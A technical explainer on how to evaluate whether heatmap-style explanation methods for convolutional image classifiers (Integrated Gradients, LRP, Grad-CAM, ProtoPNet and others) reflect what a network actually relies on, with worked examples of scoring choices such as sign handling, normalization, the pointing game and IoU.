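# How to evaluate whether visual explanation methods for CNNs identify the features a model relies on

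## What a visual explanation claims about a network

A visual explanation method takes a trained image classifier, one image and one of the classifier's outputs, and produces a heatmap, which is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each location mattered to that output. Software usually overlays the grid on the image, with warm colours for high scores. Researchers also call heatmaps saliency maps or attribution maps. Engineers use them to find out why a classifier failed, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. These uses all assume that the heatmap correctly shows which locations mattered to the network's output, and that assumption needs testing.

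### From pixels to class scores

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of learned weights, called filters, slide across the layer's input. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The layer then sets negative values to zero (ReLU, $\max(x,0)$) and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a 224 by 224 image. Its second-layer filters respond to corners and colour edges, while filters in the fourth and fifth layers respond to dog faces, birds' legs or whole keyboards. The last layers combine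 these activations into one number per class, the class score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A CNN computes a score without recording why it came out high. An explanation method has to reconstruct the reason afterwards, and the main families of methods do this quite differently.

### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A CNN is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

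$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient $w$. Each pixel has three colour values, so the heatmap uses the largest gradient magnitude among the three. A high value means that the class score is very sensitive to small changes in that pixel.

That is a fact about small changes, and it can miss what raised the score in the first place. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$, for photographs usually a black image, and accumulates the gradients along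 the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the network's output $F$ with respect to input $i$, at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For any number of inputs, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

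Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one after another and averages over every order, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they argue that Integrated Gradients is the canonical choice based on axioms, which are properties any attribution should have. Researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method within a class of methods.

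The baseline matters as much as the axioms, because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a pure black beak scores zero even if the network relies on it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, takes the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same:

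$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. In the basic rule, a unit $k$ divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

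LRP gives each input a share of a unit's relevance equal to the input's contribution divided by the sum of all contributions. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores become very large. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, therefore adds a constant to the denominator (the ε-rule). It colours positive scores red and negative ones blue.

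Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, so several rules with different heatmaps all count as LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different heatmaps for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their preprint survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify the standard rules as avoiding this problem on some architectures. Both positions can be partly right. Sarpong and Commey note that on a ReLU network without bias terms, the ε-rule reduces to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. That product depends only on the function the network computes, but this is not guaranteed for other rules or architectures.

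### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) exploits a particular design of network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used CNNs that pool each final activation map $f_k$ over all its locations into a single number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers as the class score. Swapping the order of the two sums gives a score $M_c(u)$ for each location $u$:

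$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\sum_u f_k(u)\Big) = \sum_u M_c(u), \qquad M_c(u) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(u)$$

The heatmap is $M_c$ enlarged to the size of the image. Most networks at the time lacked this design, so Zhou and colleagues removed the networks' last layers, added the pooling and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on an already trained network without changing it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weights with averaged gradients of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each activation map $A^k$, where $Z$ is the number of locations in the map:

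$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU in Grad-CAM discards locations that count against the class. Grad-CAM and CAM agree on the networks that CAM requires, and both produce coarse maps. For the common VGG network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide, and a small bird's beak may fit inside one cell.

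The meaning of a CAM value is less clear than its formula suggests. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that adding the same constant to the maps of all classes changes the heatmaps but not the predicted probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting each map's minimum fixes this problem, but it also sets the lowest location to zero, which does not show that the network ignores that part of the image.

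### Occlusion and random masks

The most direct approach is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With $P_p(x)$ for the image $x$ with patch $p$ covered, the score of the patch is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(P_p(x))$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply and changed the network's top prediction to "tennis ball".

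A single square misses cases where either of two regions would suffice alone, since the network still has the other one. RISE, a method from Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks that cover many places at once. With $N$ masks, where $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the chance of being visible, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{f(P_{z^{(n)}}(x))\, z_i^{(n)}}{p}$$

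which is roughly the average class score over the masks that left pixel $i$ in view. Neither technique needs access to the inside of the network. Both need a fill, something to put where the removed pixels were, and a photograph with a grey square in it may resemble nothing in the training data. Every family has some choice of this kind buried in it, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

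### Marked, informative, relied on

Suppose a classifier distinguishes bird species, and nearly all photographs of one species, a small warbler, show it in willow scrub. For a photograph of the warbler among willow leaves with its beak in profile, the classifier assigns the correct species a probability of 0.9. A birdwatcher asked to mark what identifies the bird outlines the beak. The probability falls to 0.2 when experimenters edit the photograph to replace the willow leaves with bare branches, but stays at 0.9 when they instead give the warbler another species' beak.

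People mark the beak, and it is informative, meaning statistically associated with the correct label, because the species differ in their beaks. But the network relies on the leaves instead of the beak. The leaves, which people do not mark, are also informative, at least in these training photographs. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is a shortcut. A network can also rely on a feature that has no association with the label, such as scene brightness, if it helps cancel noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

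We can find out which features people mark by asking them. We can find out which features are informative about the label by counting how often features and labels occur together, without using a network. But to show that a network relies on a feature, we have to show that the network's output would change if the feature were changed in a specified way. We need to specify the change because the network may react to replacing willow leaves with oak leaves but not to covering them with grey, or the reverse.

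A heatmap that highlights the leaves and not the beak is therefore correct for this classifier, and one that highlights the beak is wrong, even if it matches what a field guide would point out. Scoring the two against the birdwatcher's outline would rank the wrong heatmap higher. Even the correct heatmap is incomplete, because it shows that the classifier relied on the leaves but not whether it used their colour or their shape.

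For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to pixels on the leaf as well as the butterfly, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an object's context may contribute to a prediction. Kim and colleagues call the correct cues for recognising a class "ill-defined in general". Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to separate doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. Grad-CAM heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The heatmaps alone could not establish this. Better evidence was that 78% of the doctor images were of men and 93% of the nurse images were of women, that the network mistook several female doctors for nurses, and that accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90% after the researchers balanced the training set.

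### One photograph or a whole class

The warbler's heatmap concerns a single photograph, whereas interpretation methods identify which internal features of a network matter for a class across many images. Simonyan and colleagues made this distinction early. Besides their heatmaps, they synthesised an image for each class that makes the class score as high as possible. This image depicts the class but doesn't explain any one photograph.

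CAM's formula contains both class-level and image-level information. The weights $w_k^c$ are the same for every image, so a large weight on a leaf-detecting map is a finding about the warbler class. The activations $f_k(u)$ are specific to each image. If a warbler sits against open sky, the leaf detector does not activate and contributes nothing for that image, whatever its weight.

Strong activation also does not show that a network relies on a feature. In a car photograph from Zeiler and Fergus, the most active map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car's body, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel.

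### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is a heatmap's agreement with what the network uses, and plausibility is its agreement with what people expect to matter. The two coincide when a network works the way people suppose. When it does not, a correct method will probably produce implausible heatmaps, as Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. The warbler heatmap that highlights leaves is an example.

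The same paper also tests a method that cannot be faithful, because it ignores the network and always returns a blob in the middle of the image. When heatmaps were compared with records of where people looked in 50 photographs, the blob reached an average correlation of 0.35, against 0.28 for Grad-CAM. The order means little, since the spread across images was large and Grad-CAM came out slightly ahead on a second measure of similarity (0.37 to 0.33). But a picture with no information about the network did about as well as a real method, because photographers usually put their subjects in the middle.

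A convincing heatmap is not evidence of what a network relies on, because the viewer has only compared it with their own expectation about the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient heatmap that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, draws crisp outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and according to Sarpong and Commey's survey, the outlines looked much the same afterwards. A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects, so the outlines must come from the photograph and the method. Explanations that might each convince a viewer can also disagree with one another. The survey cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

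Measuring faithfulness requires a reference, usually called the ground truth. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as theirs. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion scores, against 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, and occlusion is itself an explanation method with its own arbitrary fill. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving network, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image. However, axioms cannot be used to determine what a particular network used in a particular photograph. Two edits could do this for the imaginary warbler only because the example stipulated their results. Evaluators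 of real heatmaps have to establish what the network used before they can score faithfulness.

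## Making different methods produce comparable heatmaps

Two explanations must have the same form before they can be scored against the same reference. Integrated Gradients returns a positive or negative number for every colour value of every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM returns a coarse grid without negative numbers. Interpretation methods often return something other than a heatmap, such as a list of filters, a set of vectors or a collection of patches from training photographs. *HIVE* (2021), a paper on testing explanations with users, notes that evaluations typically compare explanations of a single form, such as heatmaps with other heatmaps.

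In *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) altered three interpretation methods to produce heatmaps, then compared these with masks of bird and face parts. They made the changes because earlier results weren't comparable, as their survey of the field, *FICNN* (2023), explains. Apart from Network Dissection and its extensions, the visual interpretation methods they surveyed output only example images. Some researchers had assessed their methods with questionnaires, others with similarity measures or a score designed for one method.

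### VEBI: filters chosen by regression

VEBI, short for Visual Explanation by Interpretation, starts from the assumption that only a small share of a network's filters encode features important for its task. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, look for those filters with a regression. They run all $N$ training images through the network and measure how strongly each filter responds to each image, using the $L_2$ norm of its activation map (the square root of the summed squares). They divide each layer's responses by their total, to compensate for layers having different numbers of filters, and join the layers into one vector $x_i$ with $m$ entries. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$. A second matrix $L$ holds the labels, with a 1 where an image belongs to a class and a 0 elsewhere. The regression then solves

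$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|X^T W - L^T\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_j\|_1 \le \mu, \quad j = 1, \dots, C$$

Column $w_j$ of $W$ contains one weight per filter for class $j$, and $X^T w_j$ predicts which images belong to that class using only the filter responses. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squared errors over all images and classes. The constraint caps the sum of the absolute weights for each class at $\mu$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. With $\mu = 10$, the regression kept between 46 and 248 features on the four datasets that Oramas and colleagues tried.

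For a new image, VEBI multiplies each filter's response by its weight for the predicted class and selects the filters with the largest products. Suppose three filters respond with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their weights for "warbler" are 0, 2 and −1. The products are 0, 0.6 and −0.2, so VEBI selects the second filter even though the first responded more strongly. It then uses a variant of guided backpropagation to draw a heatmap for each selected filter.

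The regression predicts the true labels rather than the network's outputs, so a large weight shows that a filter is informative about a class, but not that the network relies on it. Oramas and colleagues tested reliance separately by setting the selected filters to zero, which reduced accuracy more than zeroing randomly chosen filters.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas list several changes to this method. One restricts it to the last convolutional layer, because the other two methods use only that layer. The effect of this restriction depends on the network. Their supplementary figures list the three filters VEBI picks for each heatmap when it can choose from every convolutional layer. In the examples from a VGG19 network trained on birds, every filter came from the last of the sixteen convolutional layers, so the restriction would leave those heatmaps nearly unchanged. In the examples from a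 VGG19 trained on faces, two out of every three filters came from earlier layers, some from the very first, so the restriction would replace most of the content of those heatmaps.

The published method could also select features from the fully connected layers near the network's output, which have no activation maps. Removing features selected from the whole network lowered accuracy more than removing features selected only from convolutional layers. Oramas and colleagues concluded that looking at convolutional layers alone "does not reveal the full story".

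Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also use the weights for the predicted class instead of the true class. This makes sense because a heatmap for the true class cannot explain a wrong prediction. They present this as a modification, but the original paper already describes using the predicted class.

The last change is in how the heatmaps are drawn. Guided backpropagation traces which pixels excite a selected filter, but ignores what the filter contributes to the prediction. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas replace it with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of the predicted output with respect to the filter, and they cite earlier sanity checks that favoured Grad-CAM. But for a single filter $k$, the sum in Grad-CAM has only one term, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_k^c A^k)$. The average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ therefore only scales the filter's activation map, or blanks it when negative, so the heatmap's shape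 still shows only where the filter was active.

The swap also reduces detail. Oramas and colleagues had argued against enlarged activation maps because in deep layers they make it look as if the network attended to a larger region than it did. But they regarded the drawing step as replaceable and expected to adopt a better one if one became available.

### Topic vectors

Topic-based interpretation comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They leave the trained network unchanged and split it in two at an intermediate layer. At each location $u$ this layer holds a vector $\phi(u)$ of $d$ activations, one per filter. The method learns $m$ vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ in the same space, called concepts or topics, and scores how closely each location matches each topic:

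$$v_j(u) = \mathrm{TH}\big(\langle \phi(u), c_j \rangle, \beta\big)$$

The inner product $\langle \phi(u), c_j \rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. $\mathrm{TH}$ removes products below the threshold $\beta$, because their exact size means nothing beyond the topic being absent. Yeh and colleagues then scale the scores at each location to unit length.

A small extra network turns the topic scores back into activations, and the second half of the original network classifies the image from these. The researchers train the topics and the extra network together so that this detour predicts the right labels. An additional term in the training objective favours topics that lie close to their best-matching image patches and differ from one another. To measure how much of the network's behaviour the topics capture, Yeh and colleagues compare accuracies:

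$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{topics}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{network}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the network classifies 80% of images correctly, guessing 10% and the detour 73%, the topics score (73 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.9. Yeh and colleagues call this a completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. They illustrate it with a network whose output flips whenever any one of several yes-or-no concepts changes. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so a set missing just one concept scores 0.

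Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas obtain heatmaps by multiplying the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, an $h \times w \times d$ array, by the $d \times m$ matrix of topics. The product is $m$ grids, one per topic. They interpret the values as probabilities of closeness, but a plain inner product can be negative or larger than 1. They describe only the multiplication, not the threshold and scaling of the published method.

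The multiplication has the same form as class activation mapping (CAM), but uses a topic in place of a class's weights. CAM's weights come from the part of the network that computes the class score, whereas all classes share the same topics. A topic grid therefore shows where a topic occurs in the photograph, but not whether it counted for or against the predicted class.

The number of topics is another free choice. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas used 20 topics for faces and 300 for birds, after trying different numbers until the accuracy came close to that of the ordinary networks.

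### Prototypes

ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, is an image classifier in its own right. It passes a photograph through ordinary convolutional layers, which for a 224 by 224 image produce a grid of 7 by 7 locations, and compares the activation vector $z$ at each location with learned vectors called prototypes. The similarity to prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j(z) = \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

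where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and a squared distance of 9 scores about 0.1. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds up these values, with learned weights, into class scores. In Chen and colleagues' example of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

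Training ProtoPNet takes three steps. The researchers first train the convolutional layers and the prototypes while keeping the last layer's weights fixed. They then replace each prototype with the closest activation vector from a training photograph of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a real image patch. Finally, they adjust the last layer's weights. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based models, lists ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable because its decision depends only on the prototypes and its last layer is a simple linear model.

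ProtoPNet needs the least adaptation of the three methods because each prototype already has a 7 by 7 similarity map, which Chen and colleagues already enlarge to the size of the image. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas used 20 to 30 prototypes for faces and 350 for the 70 bird species.

### Whether the three sets of maps are comparable

All three methods now produce a stack of maps for each photograph. The protocol combines the top $K$ maps into a single heatmap, converts it to a binary region and measures how well that region covers the parts that people have marked. Keeping only a few maps can discard necessary information. In the example of the concepts that flip the output, dropping a single topic would leave the others predicting nothing.

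A more serious problem with the ProtoPNet comparison is that ProtoPNet replaces the network under study. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas want to know how well interpretation methods identify the features encoded in that trained network, the base model. VEBI and the topic method examine the base model, whereas a ProtoPNet built on VGG19 has convolutional layers of the same design but with different weights after training. Chen and colleagues contrast their network with post-hoc methods because its explanations are part of how it classifies.

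In the warbler example from the previous section, the ordinary network relied on willow leaves. A ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs might rely on the beak. Faithful heatmaps for the two networks would then highlight different things, and the ProtoPNet heatmap would score higher against a mask of the beak. The higher score would come from a difference between the networks, so it wouldn't show which method explains better.

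One can defend the comparison as a test of complete systems. A hospital choosing between a ProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier with an explanation method attached may reasonably want to see both evaluated on the same images. *HIVE* takes a similar approach, comparing methods by giving users a common task. Such a test can help the hospital choose a system, but a higher score for VEBI than for ProtoPNet does not show that VEBI is better at finding the features VGG19 relies on.

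A smaller concern is that the adapted VEBI ranked first on four of the protocol's six networks, and Oramas is an author of both VEBI and the protocol. The adaptation changed both the layers and the drawing method, so those scores do not show how VEBI as published would perform.

The same researchers avoided much of this in a later paper, *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2024). They again use VEBI and topics, but they let VEBI choose from all layers and take Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) as their third method. ICE compresses the activation maps into a few components and works on an already trained network, so all three methods examine the same base model. The researchers test how much a method's output changes when it is given only part of the training data. They compare each method only with itself, so the methods need no common form.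 This kind of stability is useful to measure, but a stable method can still be wrong about which features the model relies on.

The accuracy measurement still depends on the type of method. For ICE and the topics, the researchers pass the reconstructed or multiplied activations on to the classifier, and high accuracy means that the method has preserved what matters. For VEBI, they set the selected filters to zero, and a large drop in accuracy is the good result. The two kinds of accuracy therefore cannot be compared directly.

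### Part scores instead of pixel scores

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) reduces every explanation to information about five bird parts instead of converting it to a common heatmap. The dataset contains rendered images of invented birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail can be removed one at a time. Two "interface functions" convert the explanations. $PI$ gives an importance score for each part, and $P$ gives the set of parts that are important according to the explanation.

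For a heatmap, $PI$ widens each part slightly to include its edges, then adds up the scores inside it. $P$ contains every part whose sum exceeds $t$ per cent of the heatmap's total. Hesse and colleagues set $t$ automatically, to balance finding the important parts against including unimportant ones.

ProtoPNet requires a different conversion. Hesse and colleagues draw a box around the image region that matches a prototype. They set pixels inside the box to the similarity multiplied by the prototype's weight for the class, and pixels outside it to zero. They add up the boxes of all prototypes belonging to the class, and a part belongs to $P$ if enough of its pixels lie inside the boxes. The boxes discard the variation within the similarity map, which the 2023 protocol keeps. The two evaluations therefore use quite different heatmaps for the same network, and part of any difference in its score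 may come from the conversion.

Some explanations cannot be scored on every measure. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, enters the comparison as a map that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so $PI$ is undefined for it. The published results list 0 for the two measures that need $PI$ and include those zeros in the average. LIME's overall score on a VGG16 network is therefore 0.30, although it scored 0.91 on the one measure that applied. A reader who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that LIME performed poorly on all the measures.

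Hesse and colleagues warn that there may be no single correct way to write these functions, and that comparisons between types of explanation are "not absolutely fair". But their approach does solve the ProtoPNet problem. They remove parts of the bird and record how the tested network's output changes, so they compare ProtoPNet's explanations with its own behaviour.

### Layer, resolution and class

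Other choices also affect ordinary heatmaps, and each can change which method ranks highest. Grid cells in deep layers respond to much more of the image than they cover in the enlarged heatmap. VGG-16's last pooling step shrinks its grid to 7 by 7, so each cell becomes a block 32 pixels across when the heatmap is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. According to Yeh and colleagues, each cell responds to a square of 164 by 164 pixels, more than half the area of the image. A high score drawn over the beak could therefore come from leaves 50 pixels away.

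Enlargement also gives every pixel within a cell nearly the same score, whether the software copies the value or blends it into the neighbouring cells. If an eye and a beak share a cell, no threshold can separate them. Comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients at full resolution therefore mixes a difference in grid size with a difference in method. Averaging the fine heatmap over the same 32-pixel blocks removes the difference in grid size, but it also removes the detail that may be the finer method's main advantage. Running the comparison at both resolutions would show how much of the gap between the methods depends on the grid.

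The comparison also has to specify which class the heatmaps explain. When the network misclassifies a photograph, heatmaps for the predicted class and the true class explain different things. If it labels a warbler a sparrow, the heatmap for "sparrow" addresses why it chose that label, and the heatmap for "warbler" addresses what evidence it had for the true class. Some methods cannot make this distinction. For example, attention rollout, which tracks how a vision transformer (a type of network without convolutional layers at its core) mixes information between image patches, gives one map for all classes.

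### Sign, colour channels and region size

Suppose a heatmap has six cells. A bird's beak occupies the first two cells of the top row, and its wing occupies the rest.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| beak: 3 | beak: 2 | wing: 4 |
| wing: −4 | wing: 3 | wing: −2 |

An evaluator can keep the scores' signs, take their absolute values, or set negative scores to zero, and then sum or average the scores in each region.

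| Treatment | Beak, sum | Wing, sum | Beak, average | Wing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs kept | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Absolute values | 5 | 13 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Negatives set to zero | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The beak ranks first if the evaluator keeps the signs, but the wing ranks first by a wide margin if the evaluator takes absolute values. If the evaluator sets negative values to zero, the ranking depends on whether each region's values are summed or averaged. The wing has the larger sum because it has twice as many cells, but the beak has the larger average.

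For Integrated Gradients, the signed sum over a region is that region's share of the change in output from the baseline. The wing's signed sum of 1 therefore means its evidence for and against the class nearly cancelled, while its absolute sum of 13 shows that it contributed a lot in both directions. Absolute values are useful for seeing where the network found evidence of any kind, and signed values for seeing what raised the score.

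Thresholds based on a share of the total are unreliable when scores are signed, because negative scores reduce the total. In the grid above, the beak holds 5 of a total of 6, or 83%. If the wing's score were −9 instead of −4, the total would be 1 and the beak's share would be 500%, so a rule such as "at least 20% of the total" would have no clear meaning.

Hesse and colleagues measured the effect of sign on real networks by running Integrated Gradients with and without absolute values. One of their tests measures whether heatmaps for two different classes favour the parts that belong to each class. Absolute values lowered this score from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on a vision transformer. Retraining the networks changed it by less than 0.04, so the losses are probably real. Absolute values raised a separate score, for finding the relevant parts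 without adding irrelevant ones, by only 0.01 to 0.04. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative scores help to identify regions that do not belong to a class. They also note that pixel-level tests had favoured absolute values, so the better choice may depend on the test.

Not every method outputs negative scores. Grad-CAM discards negative values, and ProtoPNet's similarities are always positive when $\epsilon$ is below 1. Setting the negative scores of Integrated Gradients to zero makes its heatmaps more like those of the other two methods, but hides evidence that only Integrated Gradients provides.

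The same issue arises within a single pixel, which has separate scores for red, green and blue. If one pixel has scores of 2, −2 and 1 and another has 1, 1 and 1, adding the scores ranks the second pixel higher, with 3 against 1. Taking the largest magnitude, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their gradient heatmaps, ranks the first higher, with 2 against 1. Heatmaps from two methods can therefore differ simply because the evaluator added the channels for one and took the largest magnitude for the other.

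### Normalization

Methods produce scores on unrelated scales, so evaluators usually rescale each heatmap, for instance by dividing by its largest value. This preserves the order of the pixels within each heatmap but erases differences in strength between heatmaps. After rescaling, a heatmap whose highest score was 0.01 looks as strong as one whose highest score was 10, even if the low scores meant that nothing in the photograph mattered much.

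Dividing each map by its own maximum discards the difference in magnitude between maps, which matters when a protocol combines several. Suppose VEBI selects two filters, one with a peak of 8 on the beak and one with a peak of 0.5 on a leaf. If the evaluator adds the maps and then divides by the maximum, the leaf peaks at about 0.06 and disappears at almost any threshold. If the evaluator divides each map by its own maximum before adding them, the leaf and the beak both peak at 1.

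## How a heatmap is scored against a marked region

Once the heatmaps from all methods are on the same scale, an evaluator can compare them with an annotation mask, the set of pixels that people have marked as a given part or object. There are several ways to score this comparison, and they can give very different results for the same heatmap.

Suppose an image has 100 cells and the mask of a warbler's beak covers two of them. A heatmap gives each beak cell a score of 10, each of 40 leaf cells a score of 2, and the other 58 cells zero. The beak cells have the highest scores, but the leaf cells account for 80 of the heatmap's total score of 100.

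### The peak and the total

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. A heatmap scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the mask and a miss if it does not:

$$\text{PG} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

If a photograph contains several objects of the class, a hit on any of them counts. The warbler heatmap is a hit, and would still be one if the leaf cells scored 9 instead of 2. A heatmap of zeros, which Grad-CAM can produce because it discards negative values, has no single highest pixel. Software that returns the first of the tied pixels would place the peak in the top left corner.

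The energy-based pointing game uses the whole heatmap. It divides the heat inside the mask $M$ by the total heat:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} H(u)}{\sum_{u} H(u)}$$

The warbler heatmap scores 20/100 = 0.2. The formula requires non-negative values. It rewards concentration rather than coverage, so a heatmap with a single bright pixel on the beak and zeros elsewhere scores a perfect 1.

The two games can give a real method very different scores. *G-CAME* (2023) tests explanations of object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects. The highest pixel from D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, fell inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its heat did. The figures for G-CAME were 98% and more than 65%. An extended pointing game lies between the two. As the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it, the evaluator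 keeps the area that holds $p$% of the heat, plots pointing accuracy for different values of $p$ and reports the area under the curve.

A miss in the pointing game is hard to interpret. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) treats the game as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) says misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. It still expects a useful method to score close to the best existing ones, because it takes their high scores as evidence that classifiers mostly rely on the objects. That inference depends on those methods being reliable, which high scores alone don't show, since even a blob in the middle of the picture can score well.

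### Overlap and its size limit

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the evaluator first has to binarize the heatmap, which means keeping only the pixels above a threshold $\tau$. For the resulting region $R$ and the mask $M$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R \cup M|}$$

IoU penalizes a region both for including pixels outside the mask and for missing parts of the mask. To separate the two errors, *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) also computes precision $P$, the shared area divided by $|R|$, and recall $Q$, the shared area divided by the area of the marked box. $P$ and $Q$ determine the IoU, because $1/\text{IoU} = 1/P + 1/Q - 1$.

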